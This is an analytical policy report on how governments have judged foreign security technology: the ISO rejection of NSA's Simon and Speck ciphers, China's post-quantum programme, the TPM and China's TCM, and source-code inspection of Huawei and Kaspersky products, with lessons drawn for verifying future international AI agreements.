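The NSA published Simon and Speck in June 2013, about three months before the reports on Dual EC. Both are block ciphers, which encrypt data in chunks of fixed size, and both run well on devices too small for AES, such as the radio tags on shop goods. In 2014 an ISO and IEC expert group began to consider adding them to a standard for such devices. Among the first countries to respond, Russia and the United States were in favour, and Norway and Germany were against.

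Opponents kept asking how the NSA had arrived at the designs. Two of the designers were editing the proposal, and one of them at first said that explaining this was not their job. The agency issued a design rationale in 2017. Ashur and Luykx, who had taken part in the discussions, wrote in *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco* (2018) that many questions remained open even after the rationale was issued.

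The argument over Simon's safety margin shows what they were missing. A cipher repeats the same operation for many rounds, and the margin is the share of rounds beyond those an attacker can break:

margin = (*total rounds* − *breakable rounds*) / *total rounds*

The version of Simon with 128-bit blocks and a 128-bit key has 68 rounds. The NSA wrote that simple patterns were detectable across 37 of them, and that other effects might add "50% or so, in the worst case". That makes 55.5 rounds, and an attacker can usually gain one more at each end, for a total of 57.5. This leaves a margin of 10.5 rounds, or about 15%, but the NSA had claimed at least 25%. When the delegates pointed this out, the NSA changed the 50% to 25%, which raises the margin to about 29%. It said that the first figure had been a very cautious upper limit. That may be true, but the delegates had no calculation they could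 check for either figure.

They also asked the NSA whether it had known in 2013 of the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. According to the opponents, its representatives refused to answer. The question was fair given the history of DES, in which the NSA knew about a powerful attack some 15 years before the public did. DES also suggests that silence can be innocent, since an honest answer might have revealed a method the agency was using against someone else's cipher.

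In three ballots of national standards bodies, the proposal won 15 votes to 8, then 15 to 7, then 14 to 8. Only the second vote reached a two-thirds majority, and the experts judged that serious opposition remained. When the experts met in Wuhan in April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue it, and four abstained. The group stressed that the decision reflected the level of confidence in the ciphers, not a judgment about their security. An NSA director replied that both ciphers had solid security and had withstood years of analysis.

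The defeat was also incomplete. In November 2018 ISO published two other standards that use Simon and Speck in radio tags, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. They came from a different committee, which deals with automatic identification. ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon standard in April 2024.

### Why SHA-2 survived and Simon and Speck did not

*The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards*, a post on the blog of the Berlin business school ESMT, blames the timing and the missing explanation. Timing clearly mattered. Opponents recall that at a 2015 meeting, an NSA delegate who had worked on Dual EC called it the "elephant in the room" and said it was time to move on. But people kept using SHA-2 after the 2013 reports, even though the NSA had designed it too. By then it had survived a decade of public attacks. Simon and Speck were new, so their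 reputation depended much more on the NSA's.

The missing explanation cannot account for the failure on its own either, because DES and SHA-2 succeeded without one. Before 2013, users were willing to assume that the NSA had good reasons it could not share. After 2013, they no longer assumed this and held the NSA's silence against it.

ISO's members could also be strict because refusing the American ciphers left nobody without encryption. Their standard already included two others for small devices, PRESENT from the French telecoms company Orange and CLEFIA from Sony, according to Tech Monitor. Users leaving SHA-1 after 2005 had fewer good choices, and NIST did not publish the winner of its later hash competition as a standard until 2015.

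All of these reasons probably contributed. Dual EC raised the standard of proof, the NSA would not meet it, and the alternatives made refusal easy. The first two were not always decisive, since another committee accepted the same ciphers for its radio-tag standards in the same year. Its members may have cared more about speed on tiny chips than about the NSA's history.

Political rivalry explains little of this opposition. The objections came from Norway, Germany and other countries friendly to the United States, while Russia sided with the United States in the first round. Over the same period, ISO was adopting Chinese algorithms. It added the hash function SM3 and two signature schemes in 2018, the phone-network cipher ZUC in 2020 and the block cipher SM4 in 2021, according to *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026) from China's Institute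 of Commercial Cryptography Standards (ICCS). Some of these algorithms also run in Chinese security chips. The Belgian delegate Tomer Ashur said that Russian and Chinese representatives were much more cooperative than the NSA in addressing concerns. Still, ISO approval doesn't oblige anyone to use an algorithm, so countries could approve Chinese designs without relying on them.

### China's search for its own post-quantum ciphers

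Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, will break much of today's encryption, including elliptic-curve systems. NIST approved its first replacements in 2024. On 5 February 2025, ICCS announced a search for China's own replacements, open to designers from any country.

ICCS gives the quantum threat as its main reason. It also cites the needs of cloud computing and AI, and a wish for more varied algorithms. It does not mention back doors, but outside experts told New Scientist that China may fear American back doors and want to be self-reliant, according to The Quantum Insider's *China Launches Its Own Quantum-Resistant Encryption Standards, Bypassing US Efforts*.

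There is also a technical reason. The main American standard for exchanging keys, ML-KEM, relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To break it, an attacker would have to solve a problem like finding the grid point nearest to a given spot. ML-KEM's lattices have extra algebraic structure that makes keys small and calculations fast, but a future attacker might exploit that structure. Wang Xiaoyun, who broke SHA-1, says that standards of this type "have some degree of security degradation", according to Fine Day Radio's *China Expected to Set New Encryption Standards Within 3 Years, Expert Predicts*. StratNews Global's *China accelerates post quantum cryptography plans* reports that Chinese researchers have concentrated on designs without the extra structure, such as S-Cloud+. The concern is not limited to China, since Germany's cybersecurity agency also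 recommends an unstructured lattice design. Leaving out the structure requires larger keys and slows connections.

Chinese researchers took part in the American process. Yuchen Wang, in *PQC in China and the development of PQC in Tongsuo*, credits Jintai Ding, of a university in Suzhou, as a co-inventor of ML-KEM, and lists other Chinese entries in NIST's competitions. Beijing wants its own standards even though the open process let Chinese cryptographers enter, attack and help shape the American ones. NIST, however, made the final choice.

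China's programme copies much of NIST's method, with published candidates, several rounds and public comment. According to Ivezic's *NGCC Round 1* (2026), outsiders reported 104 problems in September 2026, within three days of the first round's opening. An AI-assisted sweep found programming errors on the first day, and other researchers broke five of the designs on the second. These failures are embarrassing for the designers, but public review is meant to expose them. Something similar happened in NIST's competition in 2022, when a researcher broke Rainbow, one of the finalists, on a laptop.

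In the Chinese text of its slides, ICCS reserves the right to modify the winning algorithms and their implementations, but the English text beside it omits this. A foreign government considering the winners would also have reason to ask about this clause. NIST has changed winning designs before publishing them, so the clause alone is not a sign of bad intent. But a single constant made Dual EC dangerous, so even a small change can matter. A public contest gives no assurance about changes the organiser makes after it ends, unless the organiser explains those changes too.

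## The Trusted Platform Module and China's own version

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component that nearly every PC maker now includes. It can sign a report on the software a computer has started, and Nvidia's attestation works on the same principle. Among security hardware in wide use, the TPM comes closest to what researchers want for verifying AI agreements. China's counterpart is the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), one of the Chinese security chips that were running the country's own ciphers well before Beijing began looking for post-quantum ones.

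The TPM comes from the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), which AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed in 2003. All five are American, but they wanted to make computers more secure, and they published the specification. The module's origin was therefore much less political than that of a location check meant to keep chips out of China. If Beijing would not rely on these foreign modules, it will probably be even less willing to accept the chip mechanisms now before Congress.

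### How the module vouches for a computer

A TPM can create a cryptographic key that never leaves the module. Programs send data to the module, which does the signing or decrypting. It can also block decryption unless the computer has started with the expected software, so a thief who starts a stolen laptop from another operating system cannot get the disk key.

The module learns what has started because each program in the start-up sequence computes a hash of the next one and sends it to the module before handing over. The module then updates a register:

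*new value* = hash(*old value*, *measurement*)

If a malicious program loads third, its hash is already in the record by the time it runs, and no command lets it write the old value back. It can only add more measurements, and if the hash function is sound, finding one that returns the record to the expected value is impractical.

Someone elsewhere can then check the computer:

1. The checker sends the module a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
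2. The module signs the register values and the random number with a private key.
3. The checker confirms that the key belongs to a genuine module. Each one leaves the factory with a unique key, for which the maker usually issues a certificate.
4. The checker compares the register values with the ones it expects.

Whoever receives the module's report on a computer's software can refuse to deal with that computer, which is why the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman called the technology "treacherous computing". The module itself does not check whether the software is acceptable, and it has no command for shutting down the computer.

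Nothing measures the first program in the sequence, so if that program records false measurements, the computer can still produce a report that looks perfect. In 2018 researchers reported a design flaw in version 2.0, whose specification had been public for four years. The flaw let an attacker reset the registers by interrupting the power, then fill them with false values.

### Why China kept foreign modules out

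By 2006 Lenovo was selling PCs with Hengzhi, a chip the Chinese government had designed to do a similar job to the Trusted Platform Module. Nobody had published Hengzhi's specification, so it was less open than the American chip.

Only encryption products that the state regulator had certified could be sold in China, and "no foreign encryption products are allowed", according to *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015), a presentation given in Washington. The rules covered products whose main function was encryption or authentication, and the presentation listed TPM chips and smart cards among them. The rules did not cover software or firmware.

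The ban applied to foreign encryption hardware in general, so it is weak evidence that Beijing distrusted the TPM in particular. It also protected Chinese manufacturers. But Beijing had good technical reasons for caution. Version 1.2 of the module required SHA-1, a hash function designed by the NSA that Wang Xiaoyun's team broke in 2005. An attacker who can make two programs with the same hash can get the harmless one approved and then run the malicious one, and the TPM's registers will hold the same values.

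The other reason is that the maker installs or generates each module's identifying key at the factory, so a dishonest maker could keep a copy and impersonate the module later. Publishing the specification does not prevent this.

Documents leaked in 2015 showed that a CIA team claimed in 2010 to have extracted secrets from TPMs by measuring their power use. The leak came too late to explain the restrictions. The team's work is evidence against a general backdoor, since an agency that had one would have less need to measure power use. But it shows that American intelligence thought the modules were worth attacking.

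### The Trusted Cryptography Module

The TCM performs much the same functions as the TPM but uses Chinese cryptographic algorithms. The regulator issued State Cryptography Management's *Trusted computing* (2012), a standard for testing whether a module complies. A revised standard for the commands a module must accept, National Cryptography Administration's *Trusted computing* (2020), took effect in July 2021.

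| Task | TPM 1.2 | TCM | TPM 2.0 in an ordinary PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing reports | RSA | SM2 | RSA and an elliptic curve from NIST; SM2 optional |
| Hashing software | SHA-1 | SM3 | SHA-1 and SHA-256; SM3 optional |
| Encrypting data | AES, optional | SM4 | AES; SM4 optional |

Chinese companies could add the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM) to foreign designs. In *Trusted Computing Applied in OpenPOWER Linux*, Yin and Tian (2015) described how their firm, Teamsun, put a TCM on a plug-in card for a server platform built on IBM's processor technology. They wanted the platform to meet China's security standard.

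A separate module also causes compatibility problems. Windows 11, which Microsoft released in 2021, required TPM 2.0, and PCs with the Hengzhi chip had trouble installing it.

### The votes of 2009 and 2015

The TPM became an international standard in 2009, when ISO and its sister body IEC accepted version 1.2, as Trusted Computing Group (2009) announced. The TCG wrote the text and submitted it through a fast-track procedure. Approval needed at least 75% of the national bodies that voted, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module* (2009). China's position in 2009 remains uncertain, because ISO standards do not list countries' votes and the standard could have passed even if China had voted no.

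TPM 2.0 commands include a code for the algorithm to use, and one module can keep separate registers for different hash functions. A manufacturer can therefore build a TPM that uses SM2, SM3 and SM4. Microsoft's *Governments recognize the importance of TPM 2.0 through ISO adoption* (2015) presented this choice of algorithm as one of the new version's advantages.

China approved version 2.0 this time, as did 22 other countries, including Russia and the United States (Trusted Computing Group, 2015). Norway also approved it, although it was opposing the NSA's Simon and Speck in another ISO debate at about the same time.

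The Trusted Computing Group had run a forum with Chinese firms and academics since 2009. Lenovo sat on the group's board, and Huawei joined it after the standard appeared. In 2016 the group met with members of TC260, China's committee for information security standards, and a director of Nationz Technologies, a Chinese chip company, spoke there about support for the Chinese algorithms in version 2.0. This is good evidence that Chinese firms took part, but it is harder to establish how much of version 2.0 their engineers wrote.

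Offering a choice of algorithms was an easy political remedy because it let Beijing avoid relying on American ciphers without requiring anyone else to use Chinese ones. ISO members had earlier rejected WAPI, a wireless security system that China had proposed, partly because its algorithms were undisclosed, according to InformationWeek. WAPI's cipher, now called SM4, has since been made public and is one of the options in TPM 2.0.

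### Germany's objection to version 2.0

Germany was missing from the list of countries that approved version 2.0. In October 2014 its standards body had asked for the draft to be withdrawn, in comments that put the sovereignty argument more precisely than anything Beijing is known to have published about the module. DIN (2014) had no quarrel with the older standard, which it said met the German government's requirements. Its complaint was that version 2.0 took control away from the computer's owner:

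- The module is on when the buyer receives it, and the buyer cannot switch it off completely.
- Some of its keys and controls do not belong to the owner at all, and firmware or the operating system can override others.
- Manufacturers may leave out commands, including some that an owner would need to control the machine.

DIN warned that German government systems could end up under "alien control". The TCG had said the changes would help company IT departments manage machines remotely. DIN found this implausible because the companies already own those machines. DIN wanted owners to have sole control of their machines unless they chose to delegate it. Protectionism was probably not DIN's motive, because Infineon, one of the main TPM makers, is German.

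DIN also objected to how loose the standard was. Many different modules could comply with it, so compliance no longer guaranteed much. But that looseness made room for Chinese algorithms. No choice of cipher could meet Germany's objection to control after installation. China probably minded that control less because Chinese companies could make both the module and the computer around it, and so hold the controls that worried Germany.

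### What Chinese customers may install today

Lenovo's server manuals show how the rules work in practice. According to Lenovo's *Enable TPM/TCM*, customers in mainland China cannot use the integrated TPM, but they can install an adapter card with either a TCM or a TPM from Nationz. The manual warns that setting the TPM/TCM policy incorrectly can make a server's main board unusable.

China has also been extending its requirements to use national algorithms. In 2021, RFC Editor's *ShangMi (SM) Cipher Suites for TLS 1.3*, which covers their use in secure internet connections, described the algorithms as "becoming mandatory in China". In July 2025, China's standards administration published a plan to revise its national specification for trusted computing on servers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Standardisation Administration's national standard on information security technology*.

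Security modules are one part of Xinchuang, a broader programme to replace foreign technology. Taipei Times (2021) reported that a quasi-official committee formed in 2016 vets suppliers for sensitive sectors, from banking to government data centres. In December 2023 a state testing centre published a list of "safe and reliable" products that included 18 processors, all from Chinese companies. Some of the approved chips used Intel's x86 or Arm's architecture, according to EurAsian Times. Beijing was willing to accept a foreign design if a Chinese company made the product. More recently the programme has expanded to AI chips, where it aims to replace foreign suppliers such as Nvidia, according to World Trade Scanner's *China Localises AI Chips*.

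### What made partial agreement possible

Publishing the specification was necessary, because Nationz could not have built a compatible module from a secret one. But publication was not enough, since the version 1.2 specification was also public and China still kept foreign modules out.

Support for local cryptography probably helped win China's vote, because it was the change in version 2.0 that most directly met a Chinese concern. It cannot be the full explanation, since China already had its own algorithms in the TCM and could have opposed the new standard. China also gave up little by voting yes, because the vote did not oblige it to admit any foreign chips.

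Lenovo's manual is the best evidence that local manufacture matters. It excludes the integrated TPM but allows one from Nationz, although both follow the same international specification. The Nationz module may also use Chinese algorithms, so the manufacturer may not be the only difference between them. The approved processors also suggest that local manufacture matters, since some of them use foreign architectures.

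China engaged with the international standard for commercial reasons, even though it already had the TCM. CSIS's *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China* notes that separate domestic standards force Chinese companies to build two sets of products, one for home and one for export. A company like Lenovo, which sells PCs worldwide, needs a module that Windows recognises. American firms wanted access to Chinese customers, so they had reason to accommodate Chinese algorithms.

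The order of events fits a simple explanation. Chinese firms joined the common standard because they wanted foreign customers, and Beijing could let them because it still controlled who made the modules used in China. The compromise was workable because the standard was published and allowed a choice of algorithms.

### When a foreign government has to believe the report

A Chinese bank with a Nationz module has little to fear from the module's maker, since both answer to the same government. American inspectors checking a Chinese data centre would have more reason to distrust the maker. If it had kept copies of the keys, or the Chinese state had demanded them, ordinary software could sign a false report. That report would have a genuine certificate, a correct signature and the register values the inspectors expected. An American-made module would reverse the problem, because Beijing would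 again be relying on a foreign chip.

Local manufacture, which did most to reassure Beijing, is therefore what would make the module unconvincing to Washington.

An ordinary TPM protects its owner from thieves and intruders, but under an AI agreement the owner is the suspected attacker, who has the chip and can work on it for as long as he likes. In 2010 the security researcher Christopher Tarnovsky claimed to have extracted secrets from a single TPM after six months' work with a probe. A government trying to hide a data centre could fund a laboratory of people with similar skills.

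Sometimes an attacker does not need the chip. In 2017 researchers found that a code library from Infineon, one of the companies whose TPMs the TCG has certified, had been generating weak keys. Outsiders could work out the private key from them, and anyone who did this for a module's signing key could have forged its signature.

Algorithm choice can still solve part of the problem. A module could sign every report twice, once with an American algorithm and once with a Chinese one, and keep a separate set of registers for each country's hash function. Inspectors would accept a report only if both signatures were valid. Each government could then rely on its own algorithms, even if it suspected a secret weakness in the other's. This would add very little overhead, but it would not stop a manufacturer that had kept both private keys from forging reports.

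The United States and China could instead each supply its own module, which it would trust, and both modules would record the same start-up sequence. The host could carry every message to and from the foreign module, so that module would need no outside connection of its own. This would reduce the risk of spying, though a dishonest maker could still hide a few bits of data in the random part of a signature.

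Both modules would also have to measure more than start-up. A TPM's registers can show that a server started with approved software, but a limit on AI training depends on how much the chips compute over the following months.

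## Huawei and Kaspersky: source-code inspection offered to Western governments

Western governments have also had to decide whether to trust technology from a rival state after being invited to inspect it. Huawei, which makes much of the world's phone and broadband network equipment, let British examiners read its source code from 2010. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, began offering governments similar access in 2018. Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, and the United States banned Kaspersky's software in 2024, though neither government published evidence of a backdoor.

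The comparison with chip mechanisms is imperfect, because neither company's products were created to deny the West anything. Their political origin is only the country they come from and the government their makers answer to. If Western governments refused the products on those grounds even after years of inspection, Beijing's wariness of American chips is not unusual.

### The evaluation centre in Banbury

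The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010 in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but its staff answered to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and later to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. The trade blog Commsrisk called this arrangement unusual.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* describes how the British side kept control. Every HCSEC employee needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it. In 2017 three recruits failed the vetting and had to leave. GCHQ led the appointment of senior managers. The head of the NCSC chaired the oversight board, which was set up in 2014, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came from ministries,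 Huawei and the phone companies BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say when members disagreed.

The centre aimed to examine every relevant Huawei product in Britain at least once every two years, but it was small for that task. It had 38 staff at the end of 2018, according to the board's *Annual Report 2019*, and completed 39 product evaluations that year, up from 27 the year before. When the examiners found a flaw, they told the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases they could delay giving Huawei the full details until British networks had protected themselves, and they did so in 2019.

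Every year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters, but they did not judge its technical work. They never found a major problem. The centre's independence depended on a letter from Huawei authorising its director to manage its money and staff. According to the board's *Annual Report 2021*, the letter expired on 20 December 2020 and Huawei was late in replacing it, a minor lapse that the board did not think had affected the centre's work.

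Huawei also took a risk by showing its source code to an organisation that breaks into foreign communications as well as protecting British ones. The NSA has the same double mission, which made people distrust its ciphers. Huawei presumably accepted the risk because it wanted the British market and the endorsement that came with it.

### Source code and running software

Source code is the text that programmers write, and a program called a compiler translates it into a *binary*, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. Source code is far easier to read than a binary, so examiners prefer to inspect it. But inspecting the source protects the network only if the binary running there was compiled from that source.

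The way to check is to repeat the translation:

1. Huawei sends the source code to Banbury, with the compilers and settings it used.
2. The centre builds its own binary from them.
3. The examiners compare the result with the binary Huawei released to customers.
4. If the two match, apart from harmless differences, the examiners know that the software they inspected is the software on sale.

The board called this *binary equivalence*. Without a match, an examiner cannot rule out that the company added something after the inspection or left something out of the package, though a match does not show whether the code is any good.

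For years the centre in Banbury did not have all the source code, because Huawei's headquarters sent it only part of what was in the archives. When headquarters sent everything again in 2017, every new package contained more code than the old one. The HCSEC Oversight Board had already reported this problem, and the failure to rebuild a product consistently, when it concluded in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) that the centre had provided assurance that the risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated. In 2018 the board lowered its verdict to "only limited assurance".

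By then Huawei and the centre had chosen four products for a trial and rebuilt one of them, a piece of broadband equipment. No British phone company could install the rebuilt version, because it depended on other software versions that the companies' networks did not have. The board had expected the other three products to follow in the first half of 2018. At the end of that year the centre was still checking them and had postponed one to 2019.

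In 2019 the oversight board of Britain's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre said it could not be confident that the code the centre examined was the code running in British networks. The cause was disorder in Huawei's development work. Its build computers still held files left over from earlier jobs. Some compilers were so old that their makers no longer supported them, and some produced different output from the same input. British officials had first demanded better record-keeping in 2010, and in 2016 Huawei had rejected a report by the centre on many of these faults.

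Huawei then made progress. The centre had matched eight builds by the end of 2019, according to the board's *Annual Report 2020*, and in 2020 Huawei supplied eight that met the standard. It promised to do the same for every network product it sold in Britain from December 2020. But the NCSC regarded the matching as a special project that Huawei might not keep up. The centre evaluated 42 products in 2019, so for most of them it probably still could not tie the code it read to a particular machine.

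In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were running five versions of the same Huawei 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei said all five belonged to a single global product line. The board had no evidence for this, so it could not rely on inspections of Huawei equipment in other countries.

### Hundreds of flaws, none attributed to Beijing

The examiners reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies in 2018. Many were serious. Some would have let an attacker overrun the equipment's memory by sending it a message over a public connection, and some products still had default passwords.

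Inspectors found that an early version of the software in a Huawei 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions, along with 304 partial copies. That was too many to update reliably. Huawei cut the complete copies to six in a later version of the software, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

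Huawei's own rules required programmers to use "safe" functions, which check that data will fit before copying it into memory. About 11% of the direct calls to one common type of copying function were to unsafe versions. The examiners also found lines that defined a function with a safe name as the unsafe version, which would mislead a reviewer searching for the safe name. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

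Huawei (2019) said the findings confirmed that backdoors in its technology "do not exist", which went well beyond what the board had written. The NCSC said it did not believe the defects it had found resulted from Chinese state interference, but it could not have ruled out other problems, because it could not match most of the code to the products.

Careless code also makes a deliberate flaw harder to recognise. If a product has 300 flaws and examiners find nine in ten of them, 30 remain. A flaw planted by a hostile programmer would have the same one-in-ten chance of being missed, and examiners who found it would have little reason to think it was deliberate. A government that wanted access to British networks might not need to plant a flaw at all, since it could exploit the accidental ones.

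The board's complaint was therefore mostly about competence. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, which the board welcomed but said lacked a plan. By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre had reported. It had also worked with the phone companies to update or replace about half of the circuit boards that relied on an outdated operating system. The board still saw no overall improvement in Huawei's software quality that year.

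### How American export controls undermined British inspection

In January 2020, after two years of critical reports, Britain decided to let Huawei stay. The NCSC classified it as a high-risk vendor. Technology's Legal Edge (2020) summarises the reasons for the classification: Huawei had a large share of the British market, China could order it under Chinese law to harm Britain, China had a record of cyberattacks, Huawei's engineering was poor, and American trade restrictions might affect its products. The government barred Huawei from the sensitive core of the 5G network and capped its share of the rest. So Britain already accepted that China's legal power over Huawei was a risk, and thought that inspection and limits on use were an adequate answer to it.

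In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the effect was limited. The rules mostly covered products with more than 25% American content, and Huawei stockpiled parts and replaced others with chips of its own design. On 15 May 2020 the department barred factories anywhere from using American technology to make chips to Huawei's designs, and nearly all chip factories used such technology.

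The NCSC then worked through what Huawei could do next:

- It could break American export law, but Huawei said it would not, and the British government would not have accepted it.
- It could redesign its equipment around standard processors from other companies. The NCSC had little confidence that Huawei could do this securely, given its record, and Washington could easily extend the rule to cover those chips too.
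- It could make chips without American technology. The NCSC called this "a truly Herculean task" that would normally take decades. The resulting equipment would come from untested design tools, and the centre would have to examine the tools as well.
- Washington could relent, which the NCSC thought unlikely.

It concluded that gaining confidence in equipment made after the sanctions would be extremely challenging and "may be impossible". British officials had learned a great deal about Huawei's existing products from a decade of work in Banbury, but much of that knowledge would not carry over to products with different chips.

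The new rule also appeared to stop Huawei from sending its own designs and software to the centre for inspection, because the centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the Entity List too. The NCSC said that its strategy for managing Huawei was not viable while this lasted. On 1 November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that was not on the list.

An American measure meant to deny chips to Huawei disabled a British arrangement for checking Huawei's products. The measure changed the supply chain the inspectors were examining, so Washington did not have to persuade them that Huawei was dangerous. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have to plan for the same problem, because inspectors examining Chinese chips would need design files, test equipment and replacement parts that export controls might cover. The agreement would need to exempt these items, and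 later American governments would have to respect the exemption.

### The decision of July 2020

On 14 July 2020 the UK government banned phone companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and ordered them to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The minister responsible, Oliver Dowden, told Parliament that the American sanctions were new since January (Parallel Parliament, *UK Telecommunications*, 2020). The government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* attributes the decision to the NCSC's review. The move would cost up to £2 billion and delay the 5G network by up to three years, according to *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost* (Johnston, 2020).

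The NCSC's published analysis supports the purchase ban more strongly than the removal. The NCSC advised phone companies not to use 5G equipment that Huawei had redesigned because of the sanctions, but it was willing to go on managing the 5G equipment they already had. It judged that removing Huawei from all of Britain's fixed and mobile networks would be far riskier than leaving the equipment in place. Ministers chose a narrower removal spread over seven years, which avoids much of that risk, but their reasons were probably not only technical. The Council on Foreign Relations attributed the reversal to the sanctions and to a political climate soured by Covid-19 and China's crackdown in Hong Kong. The oversight board, whose members knew most about the equipment, had no input into the decision.

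Britain treated fibre broadband differently from mobile networks. Mobile operators could turn to Ericsson or Nokia, but Nokia was the only established alternative for fibre equipment, and the NCSC thought it more dangerous to depend on one supplier than to keep a distrusted one. It therefore let Huawei go on supplying fibre equipment for a transitional period, though it admitted that in almost any other circumstances it would have recommended excluding the company from both kinds of network. The inspectors, the company and the Chinese law were the same in both cases, so the decisions differed because Britain needed Huawei's fibre equipment more.

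### Kaspersky's transparency programme

Antivirus software is harder to trust than a base station. It has to read every file on a computer, it can delete what it finds, it sends suspicious files back to its maker, and it receives new detection rules many times a day. A spying program would need nearly the same powers. A detection rule can search for documents marked "top secret" as easily as for a virus.

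In 2014, by Kaspersky's account, its software detected hacking tools on a computer in the United States and uploaded an archive that turned out to include classified American documents. The computer apparently belonged to someone who worked for the NSA. The company said its founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had the archive deleted once an analyst recognised the contents. In October 2017 American newspapers, citing unnamed sources, reported that Russian spies had used the software to find such material. The company denied helping them. Even if its denial is true, the software sent American secrets to a company in Moscow while working as designed.

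In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's software. The company responded in October with its Global Transparency Initiative. In November 2018 it opened a centre in Zurich where governments and business customers could read its source code, updates and detection rules, and it later opened others in Europe, Asia and Latin America. Visitors could also build the software from the source and compare it with the public version, a check that Huawei had long been unable to provide. Over the next two years Kaspersky moved its storage and processing of suspicious files to data centres in Switzerland for customers in Europe, North America and several other places.

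Kaspersky also hired one of the four largest accountancy firms to audit how it developed and released its detection rules, and TÜV Austria certified its system for managing data security.

These measures dealt well with some risks. Swiss data centres put customers' files under Swiss law and made it harder for the Russian authorities to seize them. The accountants checked that nobody could change the detection rules without authorisation. But the governments that distrusted Kaspersky feared that the Russian state would order the company's own engineers, many of whom still worked in Russia, to make an authorised change. An engineer acting on such an order would have the right passwords and follow the normal procedure, so an audit designed to catch intruders would not detect the change.

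In December 2017 Ciaran Martin, the head of the NCSC and chair of the Huawei oversight board, advised British departments not to use Russian antivirus software on systems whose secrets Russia might want. He also said the NCSC was discussing with Kaspersky whether they could develop safeguards that outsiders could verify. He was still willing to consider Kaspersky's software for the wider market, which suggests that he was weighing the risk of each use and had not rejected the company simply for being Russian.

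### The American ban of June 2024

On 20 June 2024 BIS, which also runs the chip export controls, banned Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States. Kaspersky could not take new American customers after 20 July or send updates to existing ones after 29 September. This was the first ban under the Commerce Department's new powers over foreign information technology.

The department's case rested on what the Russian government could make Kaspersky do. The company was subject to Russian jurisdiction and would have to comply with the government's demands for information. Its software had access to sensitive data on customers' machines. Kaspersky could use updates to install malicious code, or withhold them and leave customers exposed. Other companies also built the software into their own products, so some users might not know they had it. The department concluded, without needing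 to find a backdoor, that no safeguard short of a ban would remove the risk.

Kaspersky said the U.S. Commerce Department had based its 2024 ban on the political climate and "theoretical concerns" instead of examining its products. The U.S. government had turned down Kaspersky's offer to let a trusted third party verify the products. Under the proposal, as Kaspersky described it that summer, reviewers could check the data leaving customers' computers and the updates sent to them, in real time if necessary.

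That offer came closer than most to meeting the stated complaint, because independent approval of every update would have limited Kaspersky's control after installation. But reviewers would have had the difficult job of judging a stream of new rules without delaying protection against new viruses, and one mistake could have exposed millions of computers. They also could not have made Kaspersky keep sending updates if Moscow told it to stop. American customers had plenty of other antivirus software, so the government had little reason to fund the experiment.

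### The jurisdiction argument

The argument used against both companies has the same structure:

1. The supplier keeps some power over its product after the sale, usually through updates and repairs.
2. Its home government can compel it to use that power.
3. That government may want to, especially in a crisis.
4. An inspection shows what the product does today, not what the supplier may be ordered to make it do later.
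5. So some of the risk remains, however good the inspection.

The conclusion follows, but it does not say how large the remaining risk is. If the chance of a harmful order in any year is *h*, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

Network equipment may stay in use for ten years. Over that time, an *h* of 2% a year adds up to a chance of about 18%, and an *h* of 0.1% a year to about 1%. A government might reasonably accept the second risk and refuse the first. Inspecting the code does not help it tell which figure applies, because *h* depends on the supplier's government and on how relations with it develop. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 must have raised most Western estimates of *h* for Kaspersky, although it did not change the company's code.

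Inspection can still limit the harm an order from Beijing could do, however, if phone companies are then required to test each update before installing it and to keep Huawei out of the core of their networks. Britain followed this approach from 2010 to 2020. The jurisdiction argument is stronger against Kaspersky because its detection rules changed too often for customers to test each one.

In March 2022 Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, warned users to replace Kaspersky's software, and the company sued. In April, German courts upheld the warning, reasoning that antivirus software has such wide access that it becomes a security gap once users can no longer rely on its maker.

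### Which countries kept buying

Governments reached different decisions about the same two companies:

| Country | Huawei in 5G | Kaspersky |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Barred from federal purchases in 2018; no approval for new equipment since 2022 | Removed from federal systems from 2017; sales banned in 2024 |
| Australia | Excluded in 2018 | Removed from government systems in 2025 |
| Britain | Allowed with limits in January 2020; removal by 2027 ordered that July | Advice against use on sensitive systems in 2017; no general ban |
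| Germany | Agreement in 2024 to remove it from the core by the end of 2026 and limit its role elsewhere | Official warning in 2022; no general ban |
| Brazil | Allowed in commercial networks | Allowed; hosts a transparency centre |

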